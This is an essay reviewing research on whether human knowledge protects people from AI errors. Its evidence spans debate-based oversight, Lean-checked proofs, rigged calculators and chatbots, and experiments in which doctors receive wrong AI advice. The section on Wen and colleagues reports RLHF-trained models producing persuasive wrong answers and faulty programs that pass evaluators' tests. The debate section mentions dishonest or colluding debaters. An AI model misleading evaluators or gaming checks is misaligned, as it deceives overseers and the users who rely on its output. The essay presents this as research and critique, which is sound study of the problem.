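A judge in a debate is better placed than Goldman's novice, who can only watch two experts and guess which of them knows more. But debate works only if the opponent can find the flaw and has a reason to point it out, so the two systems must not collude. The judge must also be able to settle the last disputed point. In an argument about a diagnosis, that point might be whether a shadow on a scan looks malignant, which most people can't tell.

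Irving and his co-authors also assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Beth Barnes and Christiano later described how this assumption could fail. A dishonest debater might build an argument with so many steps that an honest, capable opponent would know it contained a mistake but couldn't find it. Researchers have since tested debates and AI critics with actual judges, which is the only way to find out how often these conditions hold.

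### Proofs that a computer checks

The best real example of people relying on AI work they could not check by reading it comes from mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. A relatively small part of Lean, the kernel, does the checking.

In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Someone who knows nothing about waves can run the checker to find out whether each step follows from the ones before.

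The same month, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presented a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem gives a complete list of these groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

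The work exposed mistakes in the published arguments. Most were minor, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that its team had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes using a different route. Leading experts wrote the original papers, so their knowledge was not enough to prevent or catch every error, and it was not necessary for checking individual steps.

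The check can still be hard to carry out. Anthropic asked a mathematician who writes for Xena, a blog about Lean, to look at the company's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), his own computer ran out of memory, and he could run the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

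Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement means what people think it means. For example, Lean can prove that 3 − 5 = 0, and the proof contains no mistake. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtraction has to give a natural number, so Lean's designers chose 0 as the result whenever the second number is larger than the first.

Suppose a shop asks an AI system to prove that its software never sells more goods than it has in stock. The system writes this as "stock − orders ≥ 0", using natural numbers, and Lean accepts the proof. But the statement would be true even if customers had ordered 5 items and the shop had only 3, because Lean computes 3 − 5 as 0 in the natural numbers. An experienced shopkeeper could easily miss the problem, but someone who knows how Lean subtracts would probably spot it.

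Some misstatements are less dangerous because they make the theorem false. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zero. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3, but 0ⁿ + 0ⁿ = 0ⁿ. The misstated version is therefore false, so Lean will not accept a proof of it. People tend to notice this kind of error when they cannot prove the theorem, but they can miss one that makes the theorem too easy to prove.

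In the classification, about 5,600 lines of code contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definitions had left out a group that belongs on the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false and a proof should be impossible. The proof is good evidence, but it would not rule out a definition loose enough to let in groups that don't belong.

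A simpler problem is that the formal statement may differ from the theorem the paper announces. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of other mathematical results. Four days later Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, noted that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November Xena reported that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily conclude that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

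Lean thus greatly reduces how much an expert has to check. For the classification, someone who knows group theory and Lean has to examine about 5,600 lines instead of 43.1 million. Some specialists still worry about haste. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Most questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether to accept a job offer, have no formal statement for Lean to check.

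### Authors who may not understand their proofs

A proof can correctly establish the intended theorem without anyone understanding why the theorem is true. OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faces the same problem with the papers it receives. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The organisers worried about a flood of papers and about talks by authors who can't answer basic questions. The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 on the STOC website has 1,665.

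STOC's *Call for Papers* for 2027 limits each person to five submissions as an author, and requires all authors to be human and to take full responsibility for what they submit. Every paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. The *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare their slides, but one of them has to give the talk and be visible in the recording. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

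The organisers require the video because they want authors who can explain why a problem matters and what researchers might try next. That is closer to guiding AI than to evaluating its output, and a proof checker does not help with it. Reviewers check the proof itself from the paper, which must contain it in full, and they may use AI to help. The video is a fairly weak test of an author's understanding, because the author could rehearse an AI-written explanation and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question.

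## Experiments that plant errors in a tool's answers

A proof checker can't help someone who asks a chatbot to work out a tip or explain a tax rule, so she has to notice a wrong answer herself. The most direct way to find out whether people notice is to rig a tool to give wrong answers and watch them use it. Researchers have done this with calculators since at least 1984, and more recently with chatbots, which can add an explanation that makes a wrong answer sound right.

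### The lying calculator

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested a situation similar to Oakley and colleagues' example, in which someone types 5 × 10 and sees 500. In three studies, they told 482 students that they were helping to test a tutoring program. The students solved problems with an on-screen calculator, which gave 362 of the students wrong answers to certain problems. The students also took a 28-question numeracy test covering fractions, algebra, graphs and probability.

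The researchers counted a student as suspicious if she retyped the whole sum or entered the right answer despite what the display showed. Retyping the sum produced the same wrong answer, and a student who then accepted it still counted as suspicious. So fewer students may have corrected the errors than were counted as suspicious.

In Study 1, the calculator added 15% to two of six answers for half of the 240 students. It gave 1994 − 1942 as 60 instead of 52, and 6,766 ÷ 12 as 648 instead of 563.83. Only 20 of the 94 students who used the calculator for the subtraction showed suspicion, as did 8 of the 109 who used it for the division. When the researchers asked for feedback at the end, 4 of the 120 students with the faulty calculator mentioned that something had seemed wrong. Among the 120 students with a working calculator, two retyped the subtraction and none retyped the division, so the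 suspicious students were probably reacting to the error rather than checking out of habit.

Errors of 15% may have been too subtle. The researchers tried errors of 30%, 60%, 90% and 120% on small groups, and only the 120% errors raised much suspicion. In Study 2, with 120 new students, the calculator therefore added 120%, which turned 52 into 114. It also broke two basic rules of arithmetic, giving −9 × −7 as −63 and 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45. Study 3 repeated this with another 122 students and offered a prize for good performance.

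| Problem | Study 1 (15% added) | Study 2 (120% added) | Study 3 (120% added, prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7, shown as −63 | not asked | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9, shown as 3.45 | not asked | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

The percentages in the table are calculated from the paper's counts. For the first two problems in Study 3, the paper prints 52.21% and 38.30%, which don't match those counts. The 38.30% may have been copied from the last problem, where it is correct.

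Students with higher numeracy scores were more likely to show suspicion in all three studies. In Study 1, LaCour and colleagues' logistic model gave a coefficient of 0.20 per point on the numeracy test, with a standard error of 0.08. Five more points, or slightly more than one standard deviation, therefore multiply the odds of suspicion by e^(5 × 0.20), or about 2.7, which would raise a 20% chance of becoming suspicious to about 40%. This estimate is rough, and the true multiplier could easily be as low as 1.2 or as high as 6. For the 120% errors, the same five points multiply the odds by about 1.8 in Study 2 and 3.3 in Study 3.

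This is decent evidence that subject knowledge helps, but it isn't conclusive, because students who do well on a maths test may also be more careful, or try harder in a study they take part in for course credit. The effect is also too small for numeracy to be a reliable safeguard, since even the student whose chance of catching the error rose to 40% would probably miss it.

Most of the students who accepted 60 probably knew how to subtract 1942 from 1994 but never formed an expectation of the answer. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating it. Oakley and colleagues are therefore right that people can look at a wrong answer without having expected a different one, but they attribute this to missing knowledge, which probably wasn't the cause here.

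The wording of the problems supports this reading. Half of the students saw bare sums and half saw stories, such as one that gave their grandmother's birth year and asked how old she was in 1994. The stories made no significant difference in Study 1, where the calculator gave her age as 60. In Study 2, where it gave her age as 114, the odds of suspicion were about eight times as high with stories as with bare sums. Comparing the two studies, the researchers found that the larger error had no significant effect on students who saw bare sums. Students' knowledge of how long people live therefore seems to have helped them notice the mistake at least as much as arithmetic did.

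One problem did reveal a lack of knowledge, although the calculator worked properly. Students had to simplify −5.25². By convention the squaring comes first, so the answer is about −27.56, but only 7 of 120 students in Study 2 and 9 of 122 in Study 3 got it right. Most typed 5.25 × 5.25 and left the result positive, apparently because they thought two minus signs would cancel out. Nothing on the display could have alerted them, since it showed the positive number they expected.

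The prize in Study 3 did not raise suspicion overall. Students were suspicious in 146 of 359 cases across the four rigged problems (41%), compared with 137 of 368 in Study 2 (37%). They scored higher on the numeracy test than the earlier students, which suggests that the prize made them try harder. But the prize was only a chance of a $5 gift card for those near the top, and it gave them no reason to think that the calculator might be faulty.

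### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what happens when a chatbot gives a wrong answer with a short explanation, which a calculator doesn't provide. They used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a pen and a notebook cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. Many people first think the pen costs 20p, but then the notebook alone would cost £2.20. The correct answer is 10p. Anyone who can add and subtract can check this, so the puzzles require very little subject knowledge.

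The researchers ran three experiments and a small online replication, with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers in total. Participants could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, inside the survey as much as they liked. Hidden instructions, chosen at random for each puzzle, made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers, 25 percentage points more, and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong answers, 14 points less (the paper's abstract reports 15). People with access never opened the chat for nearly half of the puzzles, and these averages include those puzzles.

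The table shows how often people who did consult the chatbot gave its answer as their own.

| Experiment and condition | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

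Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on their own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people keep thinking about the task. Across all the experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected the answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

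The 73.2% overstates how often the chatbot changed anyone's mind. Many people would have given its wrong answer anyway, since those without a chatbot failed more than half of the puzzles in Study 1. Someone who thinks the pen costs 20p, asks the chatbot and is told "20p" counts as having surrendered, even if she had thought about the puzzle first. People who were stuck may also have been more likely to open the chat. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because the researchers decided at random who had access and when the chatbot was wrong.

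Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In Study 1, those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers. In Study 3, people rated their confidence in each answer, and were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Someone who checks an answer only when she feels unsure would therefore miss many of these errors.

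Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but hardly changed how often they followed wrong answers. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people working alone solved 32.6%, down from 46.9%. Under the same limit, those who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

Incentives and feedback helped much more. In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the other participants. They also rejected fewer of its right answers (8% compared with 12%), so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

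Shaw and Nave did not test money and feedback separately. Feedback may have mattered more, because anyone who followed the chatbot and was then marked wrong had learned that it made mistakes. The students competing for gift cards never received this tool knowledge. Participants with both incentives and feedback still did worse when they had access to a chatbot that was wrong, solving 45.5% of puzzles compared with 64.2% on their own.

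Without incentives or feedback, people working alone solved only 42.4% of the same kind of puzzles, compared with the first group's 64.2%. Nobody had taught the first group any arithmetic, so much of the difference must come from people using abilities they already had, perhaps once the feedback had warned them about tempting answers. The experiments are therefore good evidence that having subject knowledge is not enough, but they do little to show that people need more of it.

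Some participants were more easily misled by the chatbot than others. In Study 1, the odds of following a wrong answer were about a quarter as high for participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. The researchers did not find this link in Study 2, where they looked at following right and wrong answers together. In the combined data, though, higher scorers were again more likely to reject a wrong answer and solve the puzzle. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow a wrong answer, with about 3.5 times the odds in Study 1. But they rated their trust only after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust partly because they had relied on the chatbot.

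### When following the chatbot makes sense

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system that is usually right can be the best policy. Their results support this more strongly than they say. In Study 1 the chatbot was right about half the time, but people with access to it still solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for those without it.

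If people behave as they did in Study 1 and the chatbot is right with probability p, they will solve an estimated (31.5 + 39.5p)% of the puzzles. This matches the 45.8% that people solve without the chatbot when p is about 0.36, so above that level access does no harm overall. For people with incentives and feedback, who do better on their own, the threshold is about 0.53. Today's chatbots would get nearly all such puzzles right if they had no hidden instructions to fail, so most people would do best to accept their answers.

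Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out this defence by pairing a chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, with questions it almost always got wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform or of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online. Participants could always decline to answer.

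In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the conditions where the researchers measured accuracy and no money was at stake, access to the chatbot cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some participants must have given up answers they knew or would have guessed correctly. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to the chatbot raised it from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

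Financial incentives helped only a little. In three of the experiments, some participants won ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and lost nothing for declining. In the second of these, people with money at stake consulted the chatbot somewhat less often and declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, but those without a chatbot declined 41%. If every remaining answer was wrong, people with the chatbot lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, and those without it lost about 3 cents. Participants also rarely declined when the answer appeared on the screen without being requested, as AI summaries do in a web search.

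Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has mostly had good answers from chatbots has some reason to trust one about a film, and would discover her mistake only if she could check the answer. Newer models that the researchers tried were often right on five of the six questions. The experiments therefore show that deferring to a tool can do great harm when it is wrong, but not that deferring was unreasonable given what people knew. It might have helped participants to know that chatbots can be poor at visual details that few people write about, which again is knowledge of the tool. The researchers suggest testing whether teaching people how AI fails would make them more willing to say "I don't know".

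### Longer and more fluent answers

The experiments so far compare people who see a wrong answer with people who don't, so they don't show which features of the answer make it convincing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied two of these features, the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024).

The researchers showed 301 people questions with a chatbot's answers and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, on subjects such as physics and history, and others were short trivia. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

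Steyvers and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means she is guessing and 1 means she always tells them apart. Like a detection rate combined with a false-alarm rate, it doesn't improve if someone just becomes more suspicious of everything.

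People who read the chatbots' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities thus contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

A second experiment compared long explanations, short ones, and bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at judging whether it was correct. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People seem to have mistaken length for a sign of quality.

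Wording that expressed more certainty also raised people's confidence, so matching the wording to the model's own certainty might help people judge its answers. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the responses in which the two happened to match, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though they had learned nothing new about physics or history. For this purpose, the matched wording partly made up for the subject knowledge they lacked.

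But matching the wording to the model's certainty didn't help people correct the chatbot's answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answers after seeing the chatbot's, and these were no more accurate with the matched wording. When people changed the chatbot's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the chatbot had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer may be wrong is useful to someone who can look it up or ask somebody else, but someone without such help still needs to know enough to find a better answer.

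Participants who rated their own expertise in a subject above 50% did not do significantly better than those who rated it lower. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, for example, their AUCs were 0.600 and 0.579. This is limited evidence against the idea that knowledge helps people evaluate AI output, because Steyvers and colleagues asked people how well they thought they would do and did not test what they knew. Also, few participants considered themselves experts in anything on the list. The calculator studies are better evidence because they measured numeracy with a test.

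Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied fluency in a less controlled way. Over three rounds, evaluators scored anonymised chatbots' answers to questions from several disciplines on separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. They often confused the criteria, so an answer could be scored as correct because it was well organised. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on form and accepted wrong answers that read smoothly and had plausible citations. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so it is hard to tell which change made the evaluators less careful. A stronger test would present the same false claim in polished and in clumsy prose to readers whose knowledge had already been measured.

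### Wrong answers that improved with training

Companies have trained many chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that sound good, training could produce more such answers.

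Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models on two tasks. In the first, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, which they could consult. In the second, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases.

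Training hardly made the models more accurate, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. For questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' approval of its answers rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% for programs. Evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained models' answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

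After training, the models gave invented evidence that seemed more relevant, and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests, and some faulty programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote. This is less surprising given that the researchers had rewarded the model during training for passing just two very simple tests, to imitate how people check code. But it illustrates how a check used in place of understanding can fail when a system has learned to pass that kind of check.

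Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast doubt on the explanation. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually likely to reward bad answers. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they don't dispute the general worry that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

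The bugs concern how the models came to produce persuasive wrong answers, so they matter more for understanding ordinary RLHF than for understanding who notices errors. Whatever caused the change, experienced readers and programmers approved many more wrong answers from one version of a model than from another, with the same time limits and means of checking. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, so their results don't show how much additional knowledge would have helped. On the reading task, it might have helped less than extra time, since the passages were far too long for most people to read in three minutes.

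## Experiments with trained professionals

Most participants in the calculator and chatbot experiments were students or members of the public. Radiologists and other doctors have spent years learning what a right answer in their field looks like, so experiments with them are a better test of whether subject knowledge is enough to protect people from an AI's errors. If knowledge helps but is not enough, doctors should still follow wrong advice sometimes, but less often the more they know.

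### Wrong advice and years of experience

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, the radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

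When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of the mammograms and the most experienced for 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. Experience therefore mattered much more when the suggestion was wrong, though even the most experienced readers got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

Sánchez points out that real systems make far fewer mistakes and that no patient depended on these readings, so the size of the effect in a clinic is unknown. It is not necessarily smaller, because radiologists who rarely see a wrong suggestion may be less alert to one, just as people catch a smaller share of faulty trivia questions when faults are rare.

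Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, also measured what radiologists thought without AI. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, in 20 brain scans. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial AI program and once without. In ten of the scans, the program had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

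Three readers at each level of experience rated these false findings, for a total of 30 ratings per group. The inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers, a change that could easily be due to chance, and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones.

Without AI, the beginners dismissed these spots as often as the experts did. Some beginners may have recognised a harmless loop but lost confidence when the program marked it. Others may not have noticed the loop until the program marked it, and then not known what it was. Only the second group clearly lacked knowledge, and the ratings don't distinguish the two groups.

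The program also helped the beginners, who found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with AI. They recommended a further MRI scan for 21 of the false findings, up from 9. Further scans cost money and worry patients, but they also let someone who can't judge a finding have it checked.

Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when a program fails to mark a real problem, but an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes did. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and used unusually many AI errors, but the readers using AI missed cancers that they could often find on their own.

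*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of training protecting people from AI errors. Twenty radiology residents, who are doctors training in the specialty, read 15 invented breast cases written as text. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and each resident saw some correct and some wrong estimates. The residents had to choose a BI-RADS category and recommend a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check in a year. The table shows how often they and the radiologists in the 2023 study were right.

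| Study and task | Readers | Right when the advice was correct | Right when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, category | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, category | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, category | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, category | Early-stage residents | 57.3% | 38.7% |
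| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, category | Advanced residents | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, next step | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, next step | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Surprisingly, residents in their fourth or fifth year resisted wrong advice far better than the very experienced radiologists in the 2023 study, perhaps because the errors were easier to spot. The residents read a written description of each image, so they didn't have to decide whether a blurred edge was really there, and the wrong risk estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. As in the invented example of the nurse and the drug dose, knowledge protects best against large errors when the expert has a precise expectation.

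### Doctors who resisted, from a low starting point

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. It asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose a wider range of skin diseases from photographs. Wrong AI predictions lowered the public's accuracy by about 15 to 21 percentage points, depending on the type of explanation given. The drop was largest when a language model worded the explanation. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong.

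The physicians had little accuracy to lose, so this result is weaker evidence that expertise protects people than it looks. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, compared with 69.7% for the public on its easier task. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu as saying that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it. This closely resembles Oakley and colleagues' account of prediction error, but in this experiment the physician's own diagnosis was usually wrong.

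Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, so the two groups can be compared on the same task. They classed participants as "deferential" if they never got a case right when the AI had it wrong, and found more such people among the students. But this measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time. If she sees two cases that the AI gets wrong, she has a 78% chance of missing both and being classed as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that the most deferential participants had done worst on their own, since people who are bad at a task will miss more cases whether or not they follow the AI.

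The order also mattered. The share of physicians classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis and a language model's explanation before giving their own diagnosis. Their training was the same either way, so their knowledge can't easily explain the difference. This suggests that experts' knowledge protects them better if they use it before seeing the answer.

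### Training in how AI fails

Medical knowledge might protect doctors better against bad advice if they also knew that chatbots make convincing mistakes. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that has since passed peer review. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

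In the summer of 2025, physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left this advice unaltered for half of the physicians, and for the other half they inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that about 70% of each group consulted the chatbot.

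Blinded graders scored the physicians' reasoning, including the diagnoses they considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the tests they proposed. Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice on half of their cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors didn't affect scores on the other half, they lowered scores on the faulty cases by about 28 points on average.

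This is good evidence that medical training and a course on AI together are not enough. It does not show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added warning signals for physicians with similar training.

The first trial also had no group without AI, so it is unclear whether the flawed advice made the physicians less accurate overall than they would have been alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals that did measure their accuracy without AI. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were alone.

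Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a supposed human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases. Much of what looks like a problem with AI may therefore be a general difficulty with rejecting advice from a source that is usually reliable.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

Flagging an error helps a patient or pupil only if the reviewer then does something about it.

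*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both steps. Twelve experts with university degrees and teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos alone on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score and reasons for each criterion, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had altered any of its scores.

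The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's sound scores, so they could tell good scores from bad ones much better than chance, but they missed most of the errors. The share they caught rose with the size of the error, from 29% of two-point errors to 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, about as the theory predicts.

The experts changed their own scores in only 21% of the cases with planted errors and 17% of those without. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. But when the error was planted, leaving the rating alone may have been right. An expert who had given a video a 4, then saw the AI give it a 1 and disagreed, had no reason to change anything. Experts revised roughly 65 of the 312 ratings in these cases, and 17% of those revisions, about 11, moved towards the planted score.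 This is much less harm than in the mammogram experiment. The task may have been easier, but it probably also helped that the experts had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

The experts' reluctance to revise did more harm when the AI was right. In a biology video, the narrator said that DNA replicates during prophase I, a stage of cell division, when it actually replicates earlier. The AI system detected the error. All 12 experts knew about teaching but not enough about cells, and they had accepted the explanation when they scored the video alone. One remarked on lacking the knowledge to judge it.

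Dong and colleagues had not planted that error. They deliberately planted only errors that an expert could recognise without knowledge from outside the video. The detection rate therefore reflects careful viewing and judgement of teaching more than knowledge of physics or biology.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues tested whether residents who recognized that the AI was wrong also acted on that knowledge in the same case. In 19.4% of the cases where the AI's estimate was wrong but the resident chose the correct BI-RADS category, the resident still picked the next step that fitted the AI's estimate. For example, a resident might classify a lump as probably cancerous and then recommend a routine check in a year. If this is right, knowing what the image showed did not always keep residents from following the AI's error when deciding on the patient's care.

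The figure has two problems. Residents gave both answers after seeing the AI's estimate, so nobody knows what they would have recommended without it, and some may not have known the right next step. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. When the estimate was wrong, residents chose the right category in 93 of 150 cases and the right next step in 101, so in at least eight cases they got only the next step right. The paper reports 4.3% for these cases, which is at most six. This error in one half of the comparison makes the other half harder to rely on.

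The residents' confidence ratings are more solid evidence. On a five-point scale, early-stage residents gave the AI's correct estimates a median of 4 and its wrong ones a median of 3. They had some doubts about the wrong estimates but still chose the right next step less than half the time. Advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a 1 and mostly ignored them. Vague doubt seems too weak to act on. Similarly, people who missed the error in a trivia question were slightly less confident but answered it anyway.

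Sometimes a reviewer is quite sure that the AI is wrong but follows it anyway, for reasons that more knowledge of the subject would not remove. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding by the program even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk. Another said that a positive AI result unsettles the doctors who order scans, so radiologists have to justify disagreeing with it.

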